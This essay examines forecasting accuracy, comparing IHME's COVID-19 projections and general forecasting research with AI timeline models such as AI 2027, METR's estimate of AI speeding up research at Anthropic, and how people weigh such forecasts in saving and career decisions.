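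That changed when the forecast fell to 60,000. According to Politico's report, which KFF Health News summarised, President Trump "latched onto" the figure as a sign of hope. In a longer extract in Hot Air's *How overly optimistic modeling distorted Trump team’s coronavirus response* (2020), public health experts say the sudden drop gave the administration, state governors and some health professionals the confidence to suggest reopening the country by summer.

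The modellers had tried to prevent this. A press report reposted by Digby's Blog (2020) says they spoke to Birx or her team almost every day and often warned that the results depended on people keeping their distance until June. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared the model's predictions from three weeks earlier with what had happened and found them hit-or-miss. IHME (2020) had also warned publicly on 5 April that the epidemic would get dramatically worse if people eased up.

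However, in mid-April the institute itself published estimates of when each state could relax some distancing. It attached sensible conditions, including widespread testing and fewer than one new infection per million people. Still, a list of dates by state invites people to plan reopenings, and a model that didn't include a second wave was a poor basis for those plans.

### A forecast or a conditional projection

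The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defends the model as a conditional projection rather than a forecast. *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (Schroeder 2021) defines a forecast as a claim about what will happen, and a conditional projection as a claim about what would happen under some assumption. IHME's website had the heading "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020". Much of the country never had restrictions that strict, so the real death toll can't refute the projection. Germany, with about a quarter of the US population, had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, so 60,000 deaths seems possible for the United States if it had locked down. Schroeder argues that, if the projection was right, failing to lock down led to about 47,000 additional deaths by the end of May, and that the public should have read the projection as a warning.

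Schroeder, who discloses having worked with IHME's director, Christopher Murray, before the pandemic, admits that the institute encouraged the confusion. Its website also used the word "forecasting", and Murray answered critics by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." The distinction is still useful for timeline models. Kwa's claim that superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless somebody slows progress or it stalls is also a conditional projection, and people can easily repeat it without the condition.

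The assumption that states would keep strict rules can't explain all of IHME's errors. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) checked IHME's one-day-ahead forecasts of deaths in each state. If the 95% intervals had been right, about 5% of states should have fallen outside them. Between 30 March and 2 April, 51% to 76% did, which means the model was far too confident. Whether a state would still have strict rules in May made no difference to these errors, because almost everyone who died on those days had caught the virus weeks earlier.

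In an update carried by Manchester Ink Link, IHME showed that its first forecast had closely matched national deaths for a week. The national forecast could be close even though many state forecasts were wrong, because the state errors partly cancelled out. On 30 March, deaths were below the forecast interval in 47% of states and above it in 26%.

The intervals in the April versions contained the true number in many more states, but Marchant and colleagues found that this was probably because the intervals had become much wider. The central predictions were no better. The major revision in early May modeled the spread of the disease more realistically, but it did not immediately improve short-term forecasts. The intervals narrowed again, and over the next four days they contained the true number in only 23% to 55% of states.

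### Are simple methods usually better?

General forecasting research used to strongly favour simple methods. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons. None of the papers showed, on balance, that complexity made forecasts more accurate. They counted a method as simple if decision-makers could easily understand it, including how it used existing knowledge and how its parts were related. By that definition, the three-parameter model of coding uplift is simple and the 33-parameter AI Futures Model is not.

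Armstrong and Green, with Andreas Graefe, had also proposed a "Golden Rule" of forecasting, which was to be conservative. In *Is there a Golden Rule?*, Fildes and Petropoulos (2014) liked this as advice for an average situation but said forecasters should not apply it automatically. They argued that no method of extrapolation suits every problem and that no simple rule works unless the forecaster looks at the data.

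The forecasting competitions organised by Spyros Makridakis support the use of simple models. Entrants forecast thousands of time series whose later values the organisers withhold. The fourth competition, M4, had 100,000 series. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than a combination of three simple statistical methods. But the top two entries combined machine learning with statistical techniques, so the result did not clearly favour simple methods.

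Machine learning won the next competition, M5, outright. Entrants forecast Walmart's sales using 42,840 related series. According to notes from the *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), the best method was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, and the winner was an undergraduate with no forecasting experience. Nearly all of the top 50 entrants used LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. Most of them trained it on groups of related products so that it could apply what it learned from one product to others.

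The complex methods did best on the Walmart data because they had enough of it to learn from. They improved forecasts most in the middle of the range of possible sales, and at the extremes they did only slightly better than the benchmarks, or worse. There are no earlier transitions to transformative AI from which to estimate the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters, so M5 is no reason to trust a detailed timeline model more than a simple one. But the older results in favour of simplicity give little support to simple timeline models either, because they came mostly from series with plenty of past values and known outcomes to score the forecasts against.

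### How AI compares

Farmer and Lafond had short records for each technology, often only 15 or 20 years long. They could still measure forecast errors reliably because they had 53 technologies and assumed that all of them followed the same kind of process. AI forecasters mostly have one series of time horizons, plus a few surveys and company revenues from the same boom. They can calculate an error range from these but can't check it against dozens of similar cases.

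AI progress has also been less stable than technology costs. A longer history improved the cost forecasts, whereas METR's trend since 2019 did much worse than the trend through recent models. The formula for technology costs assumes that the true drift stays the same, so its intervals would be too narrow for AI.

AI forecasts are better suited to repeated scoring, at least when they predict time horizons. IHME's critics could show within days that its intervals were too narrow, and the institute had rebuilt the model within six weeks. METR can test its trend line in a similar way, but nobody can test a forecast date for the automated coder in advance.

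Timeline models differ most in how far they extrapolate relative to their data. Predicting time horizons a year ahead from seven years of measurements is a modest extrapolation. Kokotajlo's median wait for an automated coder was 21 months, but the Anthropic surveys behind his growth rate covered only seven months. If coding uplift behaved like a technology cost and he had relied on those surveys alone, error in the growth rate would contribute three times as much to the expected squared error as future shocks. He was right to adjust the rate by judgement, although that makes the forecast depend less on data. Cotra's position was worse, because her evidence on algorithmic progress covered only seven years and her median was 30 years away. By the same formula, the growth rate should have been her main worry, and it was the input she got most wrong.

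## How the forecasts have fared against events

After publishing AI 2027 in April 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again. In November 2026, it announced that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, looked likely to come in 2027 after all. The milestones have not yet been reached, so for now the forecasts can be judged only by how they changed and how well they predicted the intermediate steps.

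### Nineteen months of revisions

These are the median dates of the project's two most frequently quoted forecasters:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level or broadly superhuman AI | 2028 | about 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
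| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | about the end of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The two coding milestones are defined differently, so the size of the shift between April and December 2025 is approximate. The November change is larger than it looks, because in August Lifland expected an automated coder in January 2030, and a superhuman AI researcher comes later than that. His date for the researcher therefore moved by more than two years in 12 weeks.

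The dates moved later in December 2025 mainly because the forecasters had rebuilt their model. In the new version, AI sped up research less before it could automate coding. For the April 2026 change, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly cited new data. They had added three new AI models and METR's enlarged task suite, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. They also cited the success of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies kept predicting automated research even sooner than the forecasters did.

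The August update added the methods based on coding uplift and revenue. Lifland and colleagues said their dates were only slightly earlier, though Kokotajlo's median had moved by about half a year. In November, the biggest influence was METR's assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

Revising a forecast frequently isn't necessarily a fault. A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way the next revision will go, because they should already have made any change they could predict. All three revisions in 2026 went in the same direction. That might mean the forecasters were reacting too slowly, but it would also happen a quarter of the time if each revision were equally likely to go either way.

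A better test is whether the size of a revision follows from the new evidence. Kokotajlo's April 2026 revision roughly passes. His old median was about 43 months away. With steady doubling, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts that to 31 months. He had also lowered the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months. Together these changes give May 2028, very close to his new median. Two-thirds of the move came from a faster measured trend, and the rest came from the lower requirement, which he adopted because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

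For the November revision, the forecasters turned to simpler extrapolations and to the few model runs that matched METR's assessment, because even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the assessment implied. It counts somewhat in the model's favour that this prediction was specific enough to fail. Its forecasts of dates were much less specific. After Lifland adjusted the model's output by judgement, his 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so few outcomes could have contradicted it.

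### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. They gave each quantitative prediction a pace, where 100% means that reality kept up with the scenario and 50% means that it moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By July, with more data, a preliminary analysis gave 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

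At 65% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder it places in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between May 2027 and January 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo cautioned in February that, leaving aside any help from AI, progress would probably slow as companies ran into limits on computing power and hiring. Before allowing for this, the scenario's final stretch, from automated coding to superintelligence, fell between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

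Several of the scenario's predictions missed. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. AI was also speeding up research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping at the start. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

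Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but such predictions are easier to grade generously. For example, the scenario had coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat apps and working more like employees. The two forecasters thought they had been right about the agents' growing independence, but not especially about the chat apps.

The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged and which curve they are compared with. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this a worse indicator. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a model run that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve the team had originally published. Someone who saw the published curve in 2025 could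 reasonably count the forecast as a miss.

The grading was still worth doing, and few forecasters make it so easy. But most of the 2025 predictions extended trends that were already visible. The controversial part of AI 2027 is its forecast of what happens once AI can take over research, which nothing in 2025 could test.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best public evidence so far on how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and use of AI.

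The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), AECI grew by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR estimated the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in nearly two. METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio of 1.3 or 3.

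The 95% interval covers uncertainty within one analysis, while the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from varying the analysis. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than the others.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, so its guess of about 80% for AI's share applies only to the acceleration in October 2026. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

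Readers can't check that 80% because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can therefore examine the index for signs of acceleration but have to trust METR about the cause.

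Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August the company had publicly described the effect of AI on its research as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain and put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This evidence makes a simple misreading by METR less likely, but it doesn't independently confirm the acceleration because it all comes from Anthropic's data.

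### How the forecasters got "5 months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues needed the part of the acceleration that AI had caused. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. Other values give very different factors:

| Total acceleration | AI caused 50% | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
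| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

They then checked when AI provides a 1.7-fold speed-up in the AI 2027 scenario. That happens about five months later than METR's estimate implies it happened at Anthropic, so the real world is ahead of the scenario on this measure. At a factor of 1.3, the lead would shrink and might disappear. The comparison also covers only one measure at one company, and in February the same forecasters had judged that AI's contribution to research was behind schedule.

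The project based its new dates on several extrapolations. Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI has automated put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027, and extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them put it in mid-2028. The forecasters thought it might come earlier because neither method allows for AI speeding up progress further. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They published quickly because of the urgency and acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

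The employees' estimates deserve particular caution. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it thought a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as negative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more productive AI would need to make researchers to double the overall pace of AI progress. Cotra now works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. AI improves through better algorithms and more training computation. If the two had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to achieve that doubling. Cotra used a range of two to three. She also assumed that human labour and computing power for experiments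 matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. AI would then need to make researchers four to nine times as productive. The figure is perhaps ten by now, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own result. But her result depends heavily on how much labour matters. At the middle of Kwa's range, it would take about 240 times as much labour to make algorithms improve three times as fast. Either labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

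### Other explanations for the acceleration

The blogger nostalgebraist offered the most interesting alternative explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggesting that the change in Anthropic's models in late 2025 may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that to coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If progress had sped up once because of reasoning models and again because of AI assistance, the leading models should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

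This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, some of which had already sped up. It is also compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It conflicts with METR's guess about October 2026, for which the evidence is mostly redacted. Another year of data would help distinguish a one-off gain from AI that keeps getting better at research. After a one-off gain, the index should rise by about 29 points a year or less. If AI keeps getting better at research, the index should rise faster than that.

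The shape of the acceleration is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate, and found that this also fitted quite well. dprkay still suspected that METR was right about the current pace, but that progress had been only about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026. Other possibilities were hiring, noise, and a tendency for benchmark indexes to form straight lines because people keep designing new tests for the latest models.

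Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that computing power for experiments could still explain it. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but had grown less comfortable with them. Tadepalli's other objection is more damaging to the forecast of broad superintelligence. People who expect that to take a long time often accept that AI could automate AI research, but they doubt that it would then quickly master other fields, because it would still need data from them. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about how quickly AI would master other fields.

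Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, draws a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He moved strongly towards expecting automated AI research soon, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. He thought a doubling of progress without a matching increase in computing power ruled out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, though a shortage could still slow it later. His argument holds only if AI caused most of the acceleration, which nostalgebraist and Tadepalli question.

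Zvi Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's report than by the reaction to it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, although Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 in a report six weeks before METR's. He thought many people were belatedly starting to believe what the companies had been telling them. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

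That conclusion seems reasonable. Five of the analyses of the index could all be wrong in the same direction, and the most important number in the forecast is a guess that outsiders can't examine. But a forecaster who gave the 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance in August should have revised their forecast substantially in November, even after heavily discounting the evidence.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

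Many other forecasters underestimated progress, as the AI Futures Project did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from several groups with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months generally took between six and 18.

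| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
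| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more bullish than most. The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had forecast a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027.

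Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period because events moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. The writers meant it to show the outcome they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts, so they should have expected events to move a little more slowly, roughly as they did.

These results are strong evidence that most forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, but weaker evidence that the groups that did well were skilled. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's own numbers fell between that trend and the older one. The faster trend lasted, which made nearly every optimistic forecast look good. People who run AI companies have reasons to predict fast progress in any year, and their success over a fast 18 months doesn't show how accurate they would be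 in a slow period. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far, so they underestimated what AI could do more than how quickly it would change the economy.

### What an accurate date would show

If a superhuman coder arrives in 2027 and the rest of the scenario follows within months, AI 2027 will have been nearly right about the date. That would not show that the model published with it gave good reason to believe that date.

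The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's earlier views, not from the model. The model was a large part of why he moved his median later, so an arrival in 2027 would be stronger evidence for his original judgement than for the model.

If a superhuman coder arrives by the end of 2027, that outcome will favour the published version of Method 1, which contained mistakes, over the corrected one. Lifland's forecast using Method 1 was about 55% for this outcome as published and about 30% after all the corrections, so the published version will have given it 1.8 times as much probability. Anyone who had considered the two versions equally credible, and who looked only at the outcome, would then have to put 65% on the published version, but this would not be a good reason to restore its coding error.

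This problem is harder with METR's assessment because it concerns the research speed-up, the part of the 2025 model that titotal criticised most effectively. In that model, half of progress comes from algorithms, so a 1.7-fold speed-up overall means algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. With Lifland's values, the faulty formula reaches 2.4 when AI is 38% of the way to a superhuman coder, and the corrected formula reaches it at 61%. Nobody knows how far along AI was in October 2026, so METR's figure can't show which formula was closer.

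titotal was right either way about what the forecasters could justify in 2025. Their formula contradicted their own estimates of how much AI had helped in the past, and they hadn't noticed. The successor model fixed that and then greatly underestimated the speed-up, if METR is right. A better-argued assumption can turn out further from the truth than a careless one.

A single outcome is very weak evidence about whether a probability was right. A 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome, and if the coder hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the same comparison will favour the corrected version by only about 1.6 to 1. A series of scored forecasts can provide much stronger evidence. If two forecasters answer 20 unrelated questions, one giving 55% every time and the other 30%, and 11 of the events happen, the results favour the first by about 15 to 1.

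AI forecasts are related because benchmark scores, time horizons and revenue all rise when the leading companies build better models. If the errors on 20 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information about a forecaster's average error as two independent questions would. Both Todd's comparison and the grading of AI 2027 have this weakness, because they contain many predictions but cover only one boom.

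The most informative tests would compare the models' differing predictions for the period before the milestone, such as how much AI speeds up research each quarter. The AI Futures Project's model failed a test of this kind within three months, far sooner than anyone could have tested its dates. The dates may never be clearly tested, because the August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies or governments do slow AI development, nobody will be able to tell whether the 2027 forecast was right.

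## Personal decisions based on timeline models

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until its date has passed, but people have to choose degrees, jobs and pensions before then. titotal objected most of all to people basing such choices on AI 2027's model. There is little evidence about what people have actually done, and most of it comes from a few dozen people who described their lives in online discussions. Hardly any of it concerns a particular model.

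### What people have changed

The best-known recent case is Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who used to work at Google. *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) reported in October that Soares no longer saves for old age. *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity* (Esposito, 2026) adds that he puts the odds of AI ending humanity above 50% and has stopped paying into his 401(k), the usual American workplace pension. *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (Marketplace, 2023) describes a more hopeful couple, the economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon. They weren't saving for their children's college education, which helped pay for an expensive extra holiday. The children were eight and six at the time.

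People described some larger changes in the discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, including opting out of a workplace pension, indefinitely postponing a second child, and lowering a savings target from 70% of income to 30–50%. One person whose expected date had moved about 20 years closer within a few months compared the experience to a terminal diagnosis. They sought counselling, took antidepressants and moved into AI work, but kept saving for retirement.

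In a similar discussion, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a particle physicist said they were moving into AI alignment. A recently qualified doctor in India had ruled out training programmes longer than ten years and hoped to emigrate before automation caused mass unemployment. The doctor thought they would more likely than not be dead by 50, but still intended to have children.

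Short timelines had opposite effects on how these people handled money. A former early-retirement enthusiast had started spending more, while the doctor was saving in case AI arrived slowly and took people's jobs first. In November, after the latest shift to shorter timelines, Annapurna (2026) asked the forum LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both people who replied advised against stopping, and one had become more careful with money. Savings are useless if AI kills everyone, and perhaps also if it makes everyone rich, but they are unusually valuable if it puts people out of work and governments do little to help. A timeline model gives a date but doesn't predict which of these outcomes will follow.

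People chose whether to join these discussions, so their answers can't show how common such changes are. The two longer discussions also began before METR's trend line or AI 2027 existed. titotal reported seeing people base life decisions on AI 2027 but didn't describe any of them. Someone who looked for examples found career changes, altered savings, and postponed children, doctorates and house purchases. It's unclear how much the model influenced any of these.

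Larger surveys have covered reactions to AI in general, so they don't measure how many people act on timelines. A student can leave computer science because junior jobs are disappearing, without any view about when transformative AI will arrive. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed about 3,800 American college students and found that 16% had already changed their field of study because of AI. The students came from an opt-in panel, so they may not be typical. *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI* (Stillman, 2026) reports that 31% of students in a poll by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) had changed their career plans. Saving again changed in both directions among parents worried about AI's effect on their children. Credit Karma's *How AI is reshaping how parents think about their kids’ futures* found that 34% of these parents were saving more overall,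 while 15% had cut what they put aside for education.

### Acting on a flawed model

titotal wants a model to have either a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it. AI 2027's model, in titotal's view, had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, which would probably be shaky too, and instead advised people to make plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid any that could "blow up in your face".

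Lifland replied with the example of law school, which costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career. An applicant who sees a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive while they are still studying, and make them regret enrolling, might reasonably decide that the risk is low enough to go ahead. An applicant who refuses to give a number still has to decide whether to enrol. They are assuming that AI is far away if they enrol because it is too speculative to think about, or that it could well be close if they stay out because the future is too uncertain for big commitments.

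He agreed with the advice about robust plans but thought it was hard to follow without probabilities. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over the next 1,000 years gives the next decade 1%. Someone who gives even a little weight to the forecasts of AI companies' leaders will give it much more. Both could describe themselves as extremely uncertain, but they should make quite different plans.

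I think this is where the two sides talk past each other.

 

Lifland's example shows that everyone has to assume some probability, but they don't have to take it from AI 2027's model. They could use a survey of experts, a longer trend, or a wide range of models in which AI 2027's gets very little weight. A formal model can also be worse than none if it makes people too confident. In the 2010s, politicians defended austerity by citing an economics paper on government debt, but the paper looked much less convincing after other economists found a spreadsheet error in it.

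Some of the forecasters' defenders went further than Lifland and argued that staying in a job or carrying on with a degree also relies on an implicit forecast, usually that the next few decades will resemble the last few. They thought most people were reacting too little to AI. They also thought people could recover from the usual responses, since a talented student who drops out to work at an AI safety non-profit will be fine even if AI takes 30 years.

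People planning careers in AI policy may be unable to compromise between short and long timelines. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years might try to join the current government immediately, while someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. A person who tries to do both may do neither well, so even rough evidence about the date is useful.

Other people think timelines rarely change what anyone should do. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development say that a good project should be worth doing however the forecasts change, and that people abandon promising work because it would peak after the median date. Abandoning work for that reason is a mistake. If there is a 40% chance that AI makes a project pointless before 2029, and the project would otherwise be worth 10 in that year, it is still worth 6 on average, which is more than a rushed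 alternative worth 4. But avoiding the mistake requires a probability distribution over dates, so it is a reason to use forecasts better rather than ignore them.

### A cut-off probability

The disagreement is easier to resolve for a particular plan. Suppose that, compared with the next-best option, a plan leaves someone better off by B if AI comes late and worse off by C if it comes early. With p as the probability of early arrival, the average gain is:

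(1 − p) × B − p × C

The plan is worth taking when this is positive, which means when:

p < B ÷ (B + C)

Correcting AI 2027's model lowered Lifland's probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. If that were the event that mattered, the correction would affect three plans like this:

| B | C | Cut-off | Average gain at 55% | Average gain at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
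| 2 | 3 | 40% | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | +3.5 | +6.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | −4.5 | −2.0 |

The correction reverses the first decision but not the other two. A bad model therefore does little harm to someone whose cut-off is 90%, but someone whose cut-off is 40% needs to know whether the code is right. Lifland's applicant, with a 10% chance of early arrival, should enrol unless the loss would be more than nine times the gain.

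The probability has to be of an event that affects the plan. A superhuman coder wouldn't by itself put lawyers out of work, so a law student needs a forecast of when AI will replace lawyers, and AI 2027's coding model doesn't provide one. B and C are also guesses, and people may be more wrong about them than about the date.

The same rule explains why some people who expect transformative AI soon still save, book holidays and raise children as if it weren't coming. They reason that if everyone ends up rich or dead, their private choices won't have made much difference, so C is small. They therefore plan for the outcomes where their choices matter. This reasoning works well for pensions but badly for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, whose choice may matter most if AI comes early.

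People can also save less without stopping entirely. In *Rational retirement plans*, someone responded to an argument against saving by saying that short timelines might justify saving less, but probably not stopping, because reaching old age with no money is so bad. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* suggests scaling savings by the probability that they will be needed, then saving somewhat more than that.

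A standard economic model gives a similar answer. If q is the chance that the savings will matter, a person should plan to spend q^(1/γ) times as much each year in retirement as they do now. Here γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra money loses its value as someone gets richer. Ignoring interest, these are the shares of income to save for someone who would normally save 20%:

| Chance that savings will matter | γ = 1 | γ = 3 |
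|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% | 19% |
| 50% | 11% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% |

One person who answered Annapurna made the same point without algebra, arguing that someone who puts their chance of dying within two years at 80% should still plan for survival, because if they live they will have the rest of their life to pay for. The model leaves out the chance of losing a job to AI before retirement, which is a reason to save more.

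### Discounting a weak model

These decisions need a probability, and copying one straight from a model's output is a mistake. Holden Karnofsky explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), which was about charities. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant more, despite its lower average.

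The website BeerAdvocate handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which is what someone believes before seeing new evidence.

Estimates of charities or dates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the size of the likely error instead. If the prior and the estimate both follow bell curves, the best combination is an average weighted by the inverse of each one's variance:

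combined estimate = (prior ÷ σ₀² + model ÷ σ₁²) ÷ (1 ÷ σ₀² + 1 ÷ σ₁²)

Here σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ₁ is the standard deviation of the model's error. Errors in dates are better described as multiples of the wait than as fixed numbers of years, so it makes sense to apply the formula to the logarithm of the wait, which Karnofsky's argument allows.

Take a prior centred on 15 years and a model whose answer is three. Suppose the prior's standard deviation is a factor of 2.7, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 5.5 and 41 years. The results depend on how large the model's error is compared with the prior's:

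| Model's error compared with the prior's | Weight on the model | Combined estimate | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 80% | 4.1 years | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 6.7 years | 34% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 10.9 years | 19% |
| Three times as large | 10% | 12.8 years | 16% |
| Model ignored | 0% | 15 years | 14% |

Taken literally, the model that is as uncertain as the prior gives a 70% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. Combining it with the prior lowers that to 34%, which is enough to reverse a decision with a 40% cut-off. A model with twice the prior's error still makes the estimated arrival four years earlier, so a weak model deserves some weight.

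The error in this formula has to include every way the model could be wrong, and a published interval usually covers much less. AI 2027's Method 2 gave medians from 2027 to 2032 depending on whose parameters were used, and that range doesn't account for possible errors in the model's structure.

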